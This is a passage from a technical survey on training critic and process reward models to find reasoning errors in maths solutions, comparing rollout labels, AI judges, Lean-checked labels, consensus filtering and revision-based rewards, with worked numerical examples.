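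When a model labels the steps, an average agreement rate can hide the kinds of step it judges poorly. *PRO-Step* (2026) used QwQ-32B to label the steps of a system that answers questions by searching for documents. The researchers labelled 50 of these step sequences and agreed with QwQ-32B 84% of the time. They also compared its labels with a frontier model's using kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for steps of intermediate reasoning. Judging the intermediate steps meant deciding whether a thought added useful information, which is more subjective than checking algebra. A developer who audits a model's labels for mathematics should still report agreement separately for flawed solutions with right answers.

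### Deliberately inserted errors

If a developer starts with a sound solution and inserts a mistake, the position of the first error is known in advance. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, do this for logic problems:

1. A symbolic prover builds a chain of reasoning and verifies every step.
2. The program corrupts one step in a way that suits the rule used there, for example by applying the rule backwards.
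3. It recomputes all later steps from the corrupted one, so that the rest of the chain remains coherent.
4. For most kinds of error, it checks that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps, and discards the chain if it does.
5. Finally, it translates the sound and corrupted chains into ordinary language with the same names and background.

The errors are not trivial to find. On 100 of these chains, GPT-5 identified the first faulty step in 57.5% and Gemini 3.1 in 82.5%. Training on the chains transferred weakly to mathematics. The average ProcessBench score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 4.1 to 19.2 after training on 20,000 examples, still far below the scores of models trained on human-labelled data. The templates also limit which errors appear in the training data.

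Most inserted errors will change the final answer, so a developer who wants flawed solutions with right answers has to select for them. A program can insert many errors, recompute each solution and keep those whose answer still matches the key. In the |x| example, changing 2x = 10 to 2x = −10 gives x = −5 and then |x| = 5, so the program would keep it. If the program didn't recompute, it would leave x = 5 after 2x = −10. A critic could then spot the mismatch between the two lines without checking the subtraction, and the answer would no longer depend on the faulty step.

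Inserted errors may differ from the natural errors solvers make. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested a related idea on small solvers learning multiplication and sudoku. One fifth of their training solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an exclamation and the correct step, but the models did not learn to correct themselves. This does not show that critics would fail too, since a critic only has to recognise an error in someone else's work, but it is a reason to test critics trained on inserted errors against natural ones before relying on them.

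### Steps checked by formal tools

Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a proof mechanically, but only if the proof is in a formal language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) has a language model write formal solutions, labels their steps with a verification tool, and trains a process reward model on the labeled steps. The reward model then has to apply what it learned to solutions written in ordinary prose.

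In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) label each sentence of a prose proof. They gave Claude models theorems from public collections and asked for proofs in which each sentence came with a matching line of Lean. The models got no feedback from Lean, so their mistakes were natural. Lean then checked the lines in order, and the researchers labelled the sentence matching the first rejected line, and every later sentence, as incorrect. Because Lean can also reject a line over syntax, they used a second model call to try to separate such failures from mathematical errors. The dataset has 10,634 proofs, of which 4,264 are flawed, and no human labelled any of them.

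These proofs have no final answers to check, but the flawed ones resemble flawed solutions with right final answers, because the model is given the conclusion at the start and the error is in the reasoning that leads to it. Labeling by the conclusion alone would mark nearly all of the flawed proofs as correct.

Lean's acceptance of a proof is much more reliable evidence than its rejection. In a blind audit of 99 proofs from an early version of the data, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of the 52 labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that mostly came from the Lean code, but Claude still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in the two largest remaining categories. Training on these mistaken labels penalises a critic for accepting valid steps and so leads it to raise false alarms, whereas training on outcome labels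 leads it to miss errors.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model separately on their data and on PRM800K, with the same reward and 500 updates each. The score is defined differently in each row, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Untrained | Human labels (PRM800K) | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (held-out proofs) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
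| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench (first errors) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

Lean labels gave better results on four of the five tests. The exception is ProcessBench, the test most like the task in this report, where the critic trained on them barely improved on the untrained model. ProcessBench solutions are short and have final answers, as in PRM800K, and its annotators were more forgiving of missing justifications. The reverse mismatch hurt the critic trained on human labels. It accepted about 79% of the olympiad proofs when only 30% deserved full marks, so it accepted at least 70% of the proofs that didn't deserve them. The two datasets contain different solutions, so the experiment can't show which source labels a given solution better.

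### DeepCritic's two sets of labels

The same difficulty affects DeepCritic, which Yang and colleagues built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in May 2025. They first taught the model to write thorough critiques. To produce examples, a 72-billion-parameter model critiqued each step of a solution, then either assessed the step again by another method or critiqued its first critique, and merged the two critiques. The researchers kept about 4,500 critiques whose judgements matched the human labels in PRM800K. Fine-tuning on these raised the average F1 score on MR-GSM8K, PRM800K and ProcessBench from 34.1 to 54.1.

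Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 67.1 with human labels and 63.5 with rollout labels. In the separate ProcessBench results for flawed and sound solutions, "before" means after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning.

| Problem set | Errors located: before | Rollout labels | Human labels | False alarms: before | Rollout labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.5% | 56.5% | 60.9% | 7.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
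| MATH | 47.0% | 57.4% | 64.3% | 12.3% | 22.7% | 15.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.8% | 49.8% | 52.3% | 23.3% | 31.6% | 27.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 30.2% | 45.8% | 48.0% | 24.9% | 35.7% | 29.0% |

The critic trained on human labels located more errors than the other on every set without raising more false alarms, so its advantage doesn't come only from flagging more readily. On the three harder sets, both critics raised more false alarms after reinforcement learning. For the critic trained on human labels, this is probably because most PRM800K solutions contain an error, so flagging is more likely to be correct when the critic is unsure.

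Better labels may explain some of the gap between the two critics, but so may the larger dataset and the familiar problems mentioned earlier. The rollout-labelled set also included grade-school and olympiad problems, and different models wrote its solutions. One of the three benchmarks is PRM800K's own test set, which favours the critic trained on that data. Both critics had also learned from critiques checked against human labels, so a developer without any human annotation could not expect to reach 63.5. Neither run used plain outcome labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much they would have lowered the score.

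### FAPO's detector

Ding and colleagues built a dataset for reasoning errors in solutions with right final answers. They had Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters solve DAPO-Math problems, and kept only the solutions with right answers. Qwen3-32B then checked each solution three times for its first error, and they kept the 85,000 solutions for which all three checks gave the same result.

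They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a critic on this data with a two-part reward. The critic earns +1 if its verdict matches Qwen3-32B's and −1 if it doesn't. If both models find an error, the critic also loses |t′ − t|/n, where t′ is the step it names, t is the labelled step and n is the number of steps. The table shows a ten-step solution with the labelled error in step 4.

| Critic's output | Verdict | Distance penalty | Reward |
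|---|---|---|---|
| Error in step 4 (exact) | +1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Error in step 5 (near miss) | +1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Error in step 10 (far off) | +1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Error in a random step | +1 | 0.27 on average | 0.73 on average |
| No error | −1 | 0 | −1.0 |

A critic that detects the flaw but guesses its position still does well, so it isn't pushed into the excessive caution that exact matching encourages. In this example, a critic that guesses the position at random benefits from flagging a solution once it is about 54% sure of an error, compared with 91% under exact matching.

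Even a low penalty for naming the wrong step can have a large effect on training, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If half the critiques in a group correctly name step 4 and half name step 5, their rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 become advantages of +1 and −1. The advantages are the same when half name step 4 and half pass the solution. So once all the critiques of a solution agree on the verdict, training concentrates on finding the right step.

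The trained detector raised far fewer false alarms than the model it started from. Its F1 score on FlawedPositiveBench rose from 81.2 to 89.4, slightly above the 87.8 of Qwen3-32B, the model that supplied its labels. On ProcessBench, its F1 score rose from 77.1 to 83.3, against 82.0 for Qwen3-32B. Half the ProcessBench solutions have wrong answers, so learning from right-answer solutions didn't make the detector worse at judging the others.

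Ding and colleagues also trained a version whose only reward was the +1 or −1 for the verdict. They show the comparison as training curves without final scores, so it is hard to tell how much the distance penalty contributed. They also list different prompts for the two tasks, one asking for true or false and the other for a step number. If each version used its own prompt, the versions differed in prompt as well as reward.

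### Penalising flawed solutions in solver training

Ding and colleagues then used the detector to change a solver's reward. A wrong answer received −1, a right answer that the detector flagged received 0, and any other right answer received +1. For a 32-billion-parameter solver, this change raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38.9% to 42.4% and on AIME 2025 from 29.5% to 33.5%. The average over six tests in mathematics, science and code rose from 51.0% to 54.8%, and training time increased by less than 20%.

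The solver also wrote fewer flawed solutions. Based on Qwen3-32B's labels, the flaw rate fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond. Since Qwen3-32B had also labelled the detector's training data, it could have missed the same flaws that the detector failed to penalise. The human check avoids this problem but covered only 60 solutions from each solver across the three tests. People found flaws in 15 solutions from the ordinary solver and 9 from the new one, a difference that could be due to chance.

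Ding and colleagues chose 0 instead of −1 after an earlier trial in which they penalised flawed solutions as heavily as wrong answers. The solver ended up better than with ordinary rewards but improved more slowly at first. They concluded that flawed solutions are useful "stepping stones" while a solver can rarely produce sound ones.

Suppose sound solutions get a reward of +1, flawed ones 0 and wrong answers −1. GRPO then automatically switches from reinforcing flawed solutions to discouraging them once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. For example, if a group of eight has one sound solution, two flawed ones and five wrong answers, the average reward is −0.5, so the flawed solutions are above average and become more likely. Later, with five sound solutions, two flawed ones and one wrong answer, the average is +0.5 and the flawed solutions become less likely.

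The paper's own test of the timing suggests that an earlier switch is better. A 7-billion-parameter solver scored 32.1 with ordinary rewards, 36.8 with the default penalty, and 39.6 with a heavier penalty that starts discouraging flawed solutions once there are half as many sound solutions as wrong answers. Flawed solutions may help a solver early in training, but in this run the default penalty began discouraging them too late.

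None of this justifies rewarding a critic, early in its training, for passing flawed solutions. A solver may need to reach right answers by poor reasoning before it can reach them by sound reasoning, but a critic can already earn its reward by finding errors in wrong-answer solutions. The solver results do show that the detector's accuracy matters, because the solver improved less when Ding and colleagues replaced the detector with the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

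### What a critic inherits from its annotator

A critic trained on an annotator's labels learns the annotator's mistakes along with its standards. On FlawedPositiveBench, Qwen3-32B missed 9.2% of flawed solutions and flagged about 7% of sound ones. Suppose it labels 1,000 right-answer solutions, of which 300 are flawed:

| Label | Flawed solutions labelled sound | Sound solutions labelled flawed | Total wrong |
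|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Qwen3-32B, one reading | 28 | 49 | 77 |

The model removes about three quarters of the wrong labels, but it also flags some sound solutions as flawed, an error that never occurs with outcome labels. When fewer solutions are flawed, these false alarms can outweigh the benefit. If a fraction r of solutions are flawed, the model gives fewer wrong labels than the answer key only when 0.092r + 0.07(1 − r) < r, that is, when r exceeds about 7%. ProcessBench found a rate of 3.5% on grade-school problems, so relabelling all of those solutions with this model could make the labels worse, unless it raises fewer false alarms on easy problems.

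Having Qwen3-32B read each solution three times removes labels it gives inconsistently, but not wrong labels that come from a misconception it repeats each time. The critic can't tell those labels from correct ones. If Qwen3-32B always accepts a theorem used without establishing its conditions, the critic loses reward for objecting, just as it would under an outcome label.

FAPO's results are consistent with some inheritance of this kind. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct missed about 11 of the 521 flawed solutions in FlawedPositiveBench. Afterwards it missed about 45, close to the 48 missed by its teacher, Qwen3-32B. The student may have learned to miss the same flaws as its teacher, or it may have become less likely to flag any solution, since its false alarms also fell.

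Comparing which solutions each model missed would help separate these explanations. If the two models missed solutions independently, they would share only about 4 misses. Some extra overlap is normal because certain errors are hard for every model, so a developer should also measure the critic's overlap with a strong model from another family. If the critic shares many more misses with its annotator than with that model, people should relabel the kinds of error involved before the developer retrains the critic.

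## Filtering labels with rollouts and consensus

A developer can start with outcome labels and remove the solutions whose labels look doubtful, instead of labelling every step by hand or with a single model. Developers have filtered solutions with rollout estimates, which test whether a step can still lead to the right answer, and with AI judges, which read the step itself. Consensus filtering keeps a solution only if both methods agree about it.

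### How rollouts label a solution

To find the first error in a solution, a developer makes a rollout estimate for each step in turn. A model, the completer, finishes the solution several times from step 1, then from step 2, and so on. The developer labels the first step from which every attempt gives a wrong answer as the first error. With the eight completions per step that Zhang and colleagues use, a sound ten-step solution needs 80 completions. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *SCAN* that this took too much computation for solutions with right answers. They checked steps only in wrong-answer solutions, and accepted right-answer solutions as correct if the solver usually got the problem right.

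### Errors that a completer can recover from

A false step passes the test whenever the completer can still reach the right answer. Sometimes the error makes no difference later, as with the wrong sign in the |x| example. At other times the completer corrects the error. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution that has to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution factors 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime. A completer may then factor 481 as 13 × 37 and correctly answer 3 + 37 = 40. A process reward model trained on rollout labels scored the false step 88.9 out of 100.

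Recoverable errors are especially common in right-answer solutions, because the solver reached the right answer once despite the error. Suppose a solver writes 1,000 flawed solutions. In half of them, the error leaves a 2% chance of reaching the right answer, and in the other half it leaves a 50% chance. About 10 solutions from the first half and 250 from the second will have right answers. If the same model then runs eight completions after each error, all eight will fail in 56% of the wrong-answer solutions but in only 4% of the right-answer ones. Rollouts are therefore least effective on flawed solutions with right answers, which outcome labels wrongly mark as correct.

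A stronger completer doesn't solve this, since it can recover from more errors. When Xie and colleagues compared rollout labels with human step labels, those from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model matched the human labels for 66.5% of steps, and those from a 32-billion-parameter general model for 63.1%. In SCAN, Ding and colleagues found wrong labels for 51.8% of ProcessBench solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer and 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of these labels instead marked a correct step as wrong because the completer failed to finish a hard problem from it.

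### What more completions can fix

A success rate estimated from only a few completions is noisy. If the true rate after a step is 50%, an estimate from eight completions has a standard error of 18 percentage points. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the result as a count of successes, such as four out of eight, instead of an exact probability. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) keeps running completions until it is statistically clear whether the success rate has fallen below a chosen level, and leaves the step unlabelled if that never becomes clear.

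Both methods reduce random noise, but neither addresses recoverable errors. In the |x| example, the true success rate after the false step is close to 100%, so extra completions would only make the wrong label look more certain.

Changing the number of successes a step needs doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one eighth to seven eighths and found that their reward models got worse as the threshold rose. They recommend accepting a step if any completion succeeds. However, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that steps with only a few successes, which this rule accepts, often succeed for incidental reasons, such as a later correction, and behave in training like incorrect steps labeled correct.

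The two findings are compatible because a low success rate can follow either a correct step or a false one. A completer might succeed 30% of the time after a correct step in a hard problem, and also 30% of the time after a false step that it sometimes repairs. No threshold on the number of successes can separate these two steps. With eight completions, the "any success" rule accepts each about 94% of the time, and a rule that requires more than half to succeed accepts each about 6% of the time.

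### DeepCritic's filter

Yang and colleagues used the stricter rule for the automatically labelled version of DeepCritic's training data. A right-answer solution counted as error-free only if every intermediate step passed. They kept a wrong-answer solution only if more than half of the completions from each step before the error succeeded and none succeeded from the error onwards.

The filter can remove a solution that reached the right answer by luck, because most completions will not reach that answer. But it keeps solutions in which the error reliably leads to the right answer.

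| Flaw in a right-answer solution | Likely answer from completions after the flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finds x = −827, then writes x = 73, the right answer | −827 (wrong) | Removed |
| Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 5 (right) | Kept |
| Finds 9/20 instead of 7/22 when the question asks for numerator plus denominator | 29 (right) | Kept |
| Divides by x without checking for zero when the question asks for the largest x with x² = 2x | 2 (right) | Kept |

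The filter also removes many sound solutions to hard problems. If the completer solves a problem 30% of the time, and a correct first step doesn't make it much easier, that step has only about a 6% chance of passing with eight completions. Most of the remaining solutions are to problems the completer usually solves. They are probably flawed less often, but partly because the filter has removed the hard problems on which a critic most needs practice.

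### Repairing rollout labels

Xie and colleagues try to correct rollout labels before training. They have a language model read every completion that reaches the right answer, and they count the completion as a failure if a later step explicitly corrects the step under test. This made the labels more accurate for all seven completers they tried, though accuracy reached only 67% to 71% with the better of two judges. The resulting reward model's average ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 to 44.3, and its score for the false step about 481 fell from 88.9 to 42.6.

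This correction works only if the completion mentions the mistake. In the |x| example, a completion can take the absolute value of −5 without mentioning that the sign is wrong, so it would still count as a success.

Xie and colleagues then trained the reward model in several rounds. Whenever its score differed from a label by more than a set amount, they replaced the label with the score. This raised the ProcessBench average to 57.4. The method assumes that when the score and the label differ strongly, the label is usually wrong. If a kind of flaw is consistently labeled as correct, the model may learn to score it as correct too, and the wrong labels would then not be replaced.

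SCAN instead adjusts for the completer's ability by dividing its success rate after a step by its success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If the completer solves a problem 40% of the time and succeeds 30% of the time after a step, the step gets a label of 0.75. SCAN applies these softer labels near the predicted error, where rollouts are often off by a step or two, and avoids problems that the completer rarely solves. On ProcessBench, the share of wrong labels fell from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen completer and from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama completer.

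A reward model trained on 197,000 SCAN examples averaged 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on human labels. But it flagged about half of the sound solutions to olympiad-level problems, while the human-label model flagged about 13%. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that rollouts can't deal effectively with flawed solutions that reach the right answer. SCAN may therefore improve a critic's training data without removing many of the penalties for correctly flagging such solutions.

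Gan and colleagues build recovery into the reward model itself. For each step, their model estimates the probability that the step breaks valid reasoning and the probability that it repairs an earlier error. If p is the probability that the reasoning so far has no unresolved error, a step with break probability α and repair probability β changes it to

**p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β**

Suppose p is 1 before a step with α = 0.9, so it falls to 0.1. If a later step has β = 0.8 and α = 0, p rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. A right final answer can therefore be consistent with an earlier error. Removing the repair probability lowered the model's ProcessBench score slightly, from 65.8 to 64.5. However, a final label of "correct" still pushes p towards 1. If the solver never repaired the error, as in the |x| example, the model can match that label only by giving the error too low an α or a later step too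 high a β.

### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues added an independent check. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read each solution and judged every step, and they kept the solution only if this judge and the rollouts placed the first error at the same step or both found no error. For a flawed solution with a right answer, there are four possible results:

| Rollouts | AI judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
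| No error | No error | Kept with the wrong label |
| No error | Error | Dropped |
| Error | No error, or error at a different step | Dropped |
| Error | Error at the same step | Kept, with the right label if both found the true error |

The last row is the only one that can reward a critic for a true flag, and it should be rare because rollouts seldom reveal errors in these solutions. As a result, the judge's verdict alone usually determines whether a solution stays, even though the filter appears to require two independent opinions.

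About 40% of 860,000 examples passed the filter. On ProcessBench, a reward model trained on the examples that passed did about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set (46.5), and better than one trained on the rollout labels (40.1). Human labels still gave better results than consensus filtering.

For their released models, Zhang and colleagues filtered a larger set of 3 million examples down to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench and the 72-billion-parameter model averaged 78.3, compared with 61.2 for the judge used to filter their data. The larger dataset probably accounts for some of this improvement, and Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the same 3 million examples using only the judge's labels.

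Hard labels mark a step correct if any completion succeeds, while soft labels record the share of completions that succeed. The two gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were much better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference. Soft labels give many correct steps a value below 1, which makes it harder for the model to tell them from incorrect ones.

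Rollout quality still matters in a consensus filter. In SCAN, Ding and colleagues used QwQ-32B as the judge and trained on 100,000 examples. Their model averaged 52.5 with ordinary rollouts and 60.8 with SCAN's corrected ones.

### Dropping a solution or relabelling it

The filter drops a solution when the judge finds an error and the rollouts don't. A critic can no longer lose reward for flagging that solution, but it doesn't gain any either.

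Suppose 300 of 1,000 right-answer solutions are flawed and, for simplicity, that the rollouts accept every solution. The judge flags 60% of the flawed solutions and 5% of the sound ones, so the filter drops 180 flawed solutions and 35 sound ones. Of the 785 that remain, 120 (15.3%) are flawed. The developer could instead trust the judge and relabel the 215 disputed solutions as "error".

| Treatment | Solutions kept | Wrong labels | True flags that earn a reward |
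|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels | 1,000 | 300 | 0 |
| Drop disputed solutions | 785 | 120 | 0 |
| Relabel disputed solutions | 1,000 | 155 | 180 |

Relabelling the flagged solutions leaves more wrong labels than dropping them, because the judge's 35 false alarms become training examples. But it also gives the critic 180 examples in which flagging a right-answer solution earns a reward. At this flaw rate, 84% of the new "error" labels are right, compared with 39% if only 5% of the solutions were flawed. With this judge, most of the new labels are right only when the flaw rate is above about 8%.

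A third option is to have people check the disputed solutions. They would confirm 180 flaws by reading 215 solutions, but would need to read about 600 randomly drawn solutions to find as many.

Dropping data may still be enough for some purposes, since the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered data found errors about as often in solutions with right final answers as in those with wrong ones.

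The filter also drops wrong-answer solutions, because the judge and the rollouts often disagree about exactly which step is wrong, and this can cancel the benefit. Suppose the developer also starts with 1,000 wrong-answer solutions, and 400 pass the filter. Before filtering, a perfect step checker would correctly flag 1,300 solutions, and the label would penalise 300 of those flags, or 23%. After filtering, the label would penalise 120 of 520 correct flags, which is also 23%. If the developer then randomly reduces the right-answer solutions to 400, about 61 of them will be flawed, and the penalised share falls to 13%. A developer should therefore rebalance the data after filtering.

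### Shared blind spots

The 15.3% figure depends on the judge catching 60% of the flaws in right-answer solutions. With r for the flaw rate, R for the judge's recall and F for its false alarm rate, the flaw rate after filtering is

**r(1 − R) / [r(1 − R) + (1 − r)(1 − F)]**

If the judge is more lenient when the final answer is right and catches only 30% of the flaws, 210 flawed solutions remain and the rate is 24%. The rate could be higher on hard problems. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct located 36.6% of errors and raised false alarms on 9.1% of sound solutions. With the 51.8% flaw rate on that set, about 43% of the right-answer solutions left after filtering would be flawed. The figure may be lower, since a flag on the wrong step would also remove a flawed solution.

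The average rate can also hide that most of the missed flaws are of one kind. Suppose half of the 300 flaws are calculation slips, of which the judge catches 90%, and half are unjustified assumptions, of which it catches 30%. It still catches 60% overall, but 105 of the 120 flawed solutions that remain contain unjustified assumptions. The critic would then learn from fairly consistent labels to pass unjustified assumptions. SCAN's reward model had a similar weakness in a small test, where it caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors.

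### Adding more judges

A second judge helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine models from seven families added to one another. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, Kohli estimates the number of effectively independent votes as

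**k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]**

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. An unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

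Using models from different companies may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked model judges to choose the better of two responses. Errors by GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, although each judge was right more than 90% of the time. The errors of a frontier model and a smaller open model had a correlation of 0.07.

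The table applies these correlations to the worked example. Each judge catches 60% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound solutions, and the filter drops a solution if either judge flags it.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Flawed solutions left | Sound solutions left | Flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 48 | 632 | 7.1% |
| 0.07 (frontier and open model) | 53 | 634 | 7.7% |
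| 0.39 (average in Kohli's panel) | 76 | 645 | 10.6% |
| 0.56 (three frontier models) | 88 | 650 | 12.0% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 120 | 665 | 15.3% |

Neither study measured errors in checking mathematical steps, so these results are only a guide. Pairing a frontier model with an open one also helps less than the table suggests if the open model is a weaker judge. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the open models were right only about two thirds of the time. Adding five of them to six frontier models doubled the number of effective votes, but the combined majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models above.

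The flaw rate also depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. With three independent judges of the same quality, dropping a solution only when a majority flags it would leave a flaw rate of 13.2%. Dropping it when any judge flags it would leave 3.1%, but would also discard 100 sound solutions. The stricter rule makes sense for dropping, because right-answer solutions are easy to replace. For relabelling, a majority is safer, because every false alarm that becomes a label trains the critic to flag sound reasoning.

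A judge that reports its confidence would let a developer use both treatments. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built a judge that gives a probability for each possible position of the first error, including "none". It was not trained on step labels, but scored 77.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 72.2 in the same test for the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues released. A developer could relabel solutions that such a judge rates as almost certainly flawed, keep those it rates as almost certainly sound, and drop the rest or have people review them. The developer would first need to check the probabilities on hard problems. When the same judge estimated whether final answers were right on problems that a solver mostly failed, it gave an average probability of 28%, but only 17% of the answers were right.

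## Changing the reward when the labels cannot be cleaned

If a developer has no annotators, and no AI judge accurate enough to relabel or filter solutions, they can only change how the critic's reward depends on the existing outcome labels. Most such changes reduce the penalties for true flags and false alarms by the same amount. The exception is a second check on the critique itself.

### Rewarding the revision

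In February 2026, Yang and colleagues added a second reward to their 0.7-or-0 rule. The model uses the critique to revise the solution n times, and a program counts how many of the revisions (k) reach the right answer. The critique gets an extra 0.7 × k/n if its verdict was "error", or 0.1 × k/n if its verdict was "no error". To save computation, they used only one revision (n = 1).

In the |x| example, critique A reports the subtraction error, and the solver redoes the step and answers 5 again. Critique A earns 0 for its verdict and 0.7 for the revision. Critique B passes the solution and the answer stays at 5, so critique B earns 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

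| Solution | Verdict | Plain reward | Revision right | Revision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Error | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Wrong answer | No error | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Right answer, sound or flawed | Error | 0 | **0.7** | 0 |
| Right answer, sound or flawed | No error | 0.7 | **0.8** | 0.7 |

The gap between the rewards for passing and flagging shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1. When a solution's final answer is right, a flag earns at most 0.7, which is the least a pass can earn.

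A false alarm on a sound solution gains just as much, because the program compares only final answers. If the solver rewrites the sound solution and gets the same answer, the false alarm earns 0.7 instead of 0. It may even earn more than a true flag, because a solver that rechecks sound work will usually reach the same answer again. In the solution that finds x = −827 and then writes 73, the right answer, a solver that acts on a true flag may end at −827, and the flag then earns nothing.

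The extra reward therefore makes the critic more willing to flag everything. If every revision succeeds, flagging earns more reward than passing once the chance of a wrong answer exceeds 7%, compared with 50% under the plain rule. If instead a flag leads the solver to fix 30% of wrong answers and spoil 40% of right ones, while a pass changes nothing, the threshold is about 29%.

GRPO can also undo the change. In the earlier example, two of eight critiques flagged a flawed solution with a right answer. If every revision succeeds, the two flags each get a reward of 0.7 and the other critiques get 0.8, but GRPO divides by the small standard deviation of these rewards, so the advantages are still −1.73 and +0.58. If one of the two flags leads to a wrong revision, that flag receives nearly all the penalty (−2.63), and the successful flag is just above average (+0.05). Reducing the reward gap has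 more effect in mixed groups like Yang and colleagues'.

They designed the revision reward for a different problem, critiques that reach the right verdict by luck, and it suits that purpose. On a wrong-answer solution, a critique that flags a correct step will usually earn 0.7, while one that leads to a right revision earns 1.4. On MATH-500, the extra reward improved Qwen2.5-7B at both solving and critiquing. They report this as training curves and score the critiques against outcome labels, so the results can't show whether the critic reported more errors in solutions with right answers.

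### What other revision rewards pay

Three other methods also use the revised answer. The table shows the reward each would give a critic on a flawed solution with a right answer, assuming that a pass leaves the answer unchanged.

| Reward | Pass | True flag, revision right | True flag, revision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, with revision | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| RefCritic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
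| Critique-RL, first stage | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Critique-RL, second stage | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| ReCrit's rule, if applied to a critic | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1 |

In RefCritic, Tang and colleagues reward revisions only when the critic flags a solution with a wrong answer, and a critic that correctly flags flawed reasoning in a solution with a right answer still gets no reward. The revision reward did make critiques more useful. When they continued training one critic with and without it, the solver's accuracy after revision on AIME 2025 was 21.2% with the reward and 19.6% without it. On OlympiadBench, it was 55.7% with the reward and 53.6% without it.

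Xi and colleagues come closer to removing the penalty. In the second stage of Critique-RL, a correct revision earns 1 and agreement with the outcome label adds only 0.2. However, that stage also penalises the critic for moving away from the first-stage model, which was trained with the plain outcome reward.

Dropping the 0.2 would make a pass and a successful flag worth the same. When Xi and colleagues removed it along with the penalty for moving away, agreement with outcome labels on MATH fell from 82.8% to 77.7%. Some of that drop could come from correct flags. But the critic also became less useful, since the solver's accuracy after revision fell from 48.6% to 47.3% on MATH and from 56.7% to 53.5% on AQuA, a multiple-choice set.

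Their early trials suggest why. A critic that earned reward only when the revised answer was right became too cautious and encouraged the solver to leave its answers alone. When the critic instead earned 1.0 for repairing a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a right one, the solver abandoned more right answers.

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that receives criticism. The model answers a science question, gets a stock reply that challenges, queries or endorses the answer, and then answers again. Going from wrong to right earns 1.0, staying right 0.6, staying wrong −0.1, and going from right to wrong −1.0. For a 9-billion-parameter model, the gain from the second attempt was 0.11 points before this training, 0.17 after training with a reward for the final answer alone, and 4.21 after training with a reward that distinguished the four transitions.

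ReCrit does not reward critics, but a developer could reward one by the same rule. Correctly flagging a flaw would then earn 0.6, the same as passing the solution, if the solver kept the right answer when revising. If the solver kept it only 90% of the time, flagging would average 0.44. The rule also gives the solver no reason to fix the flaw, since it gets 0.6 for keeping a right answer whether or not it fixes the reasoning.

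### Paying more for a correct flag

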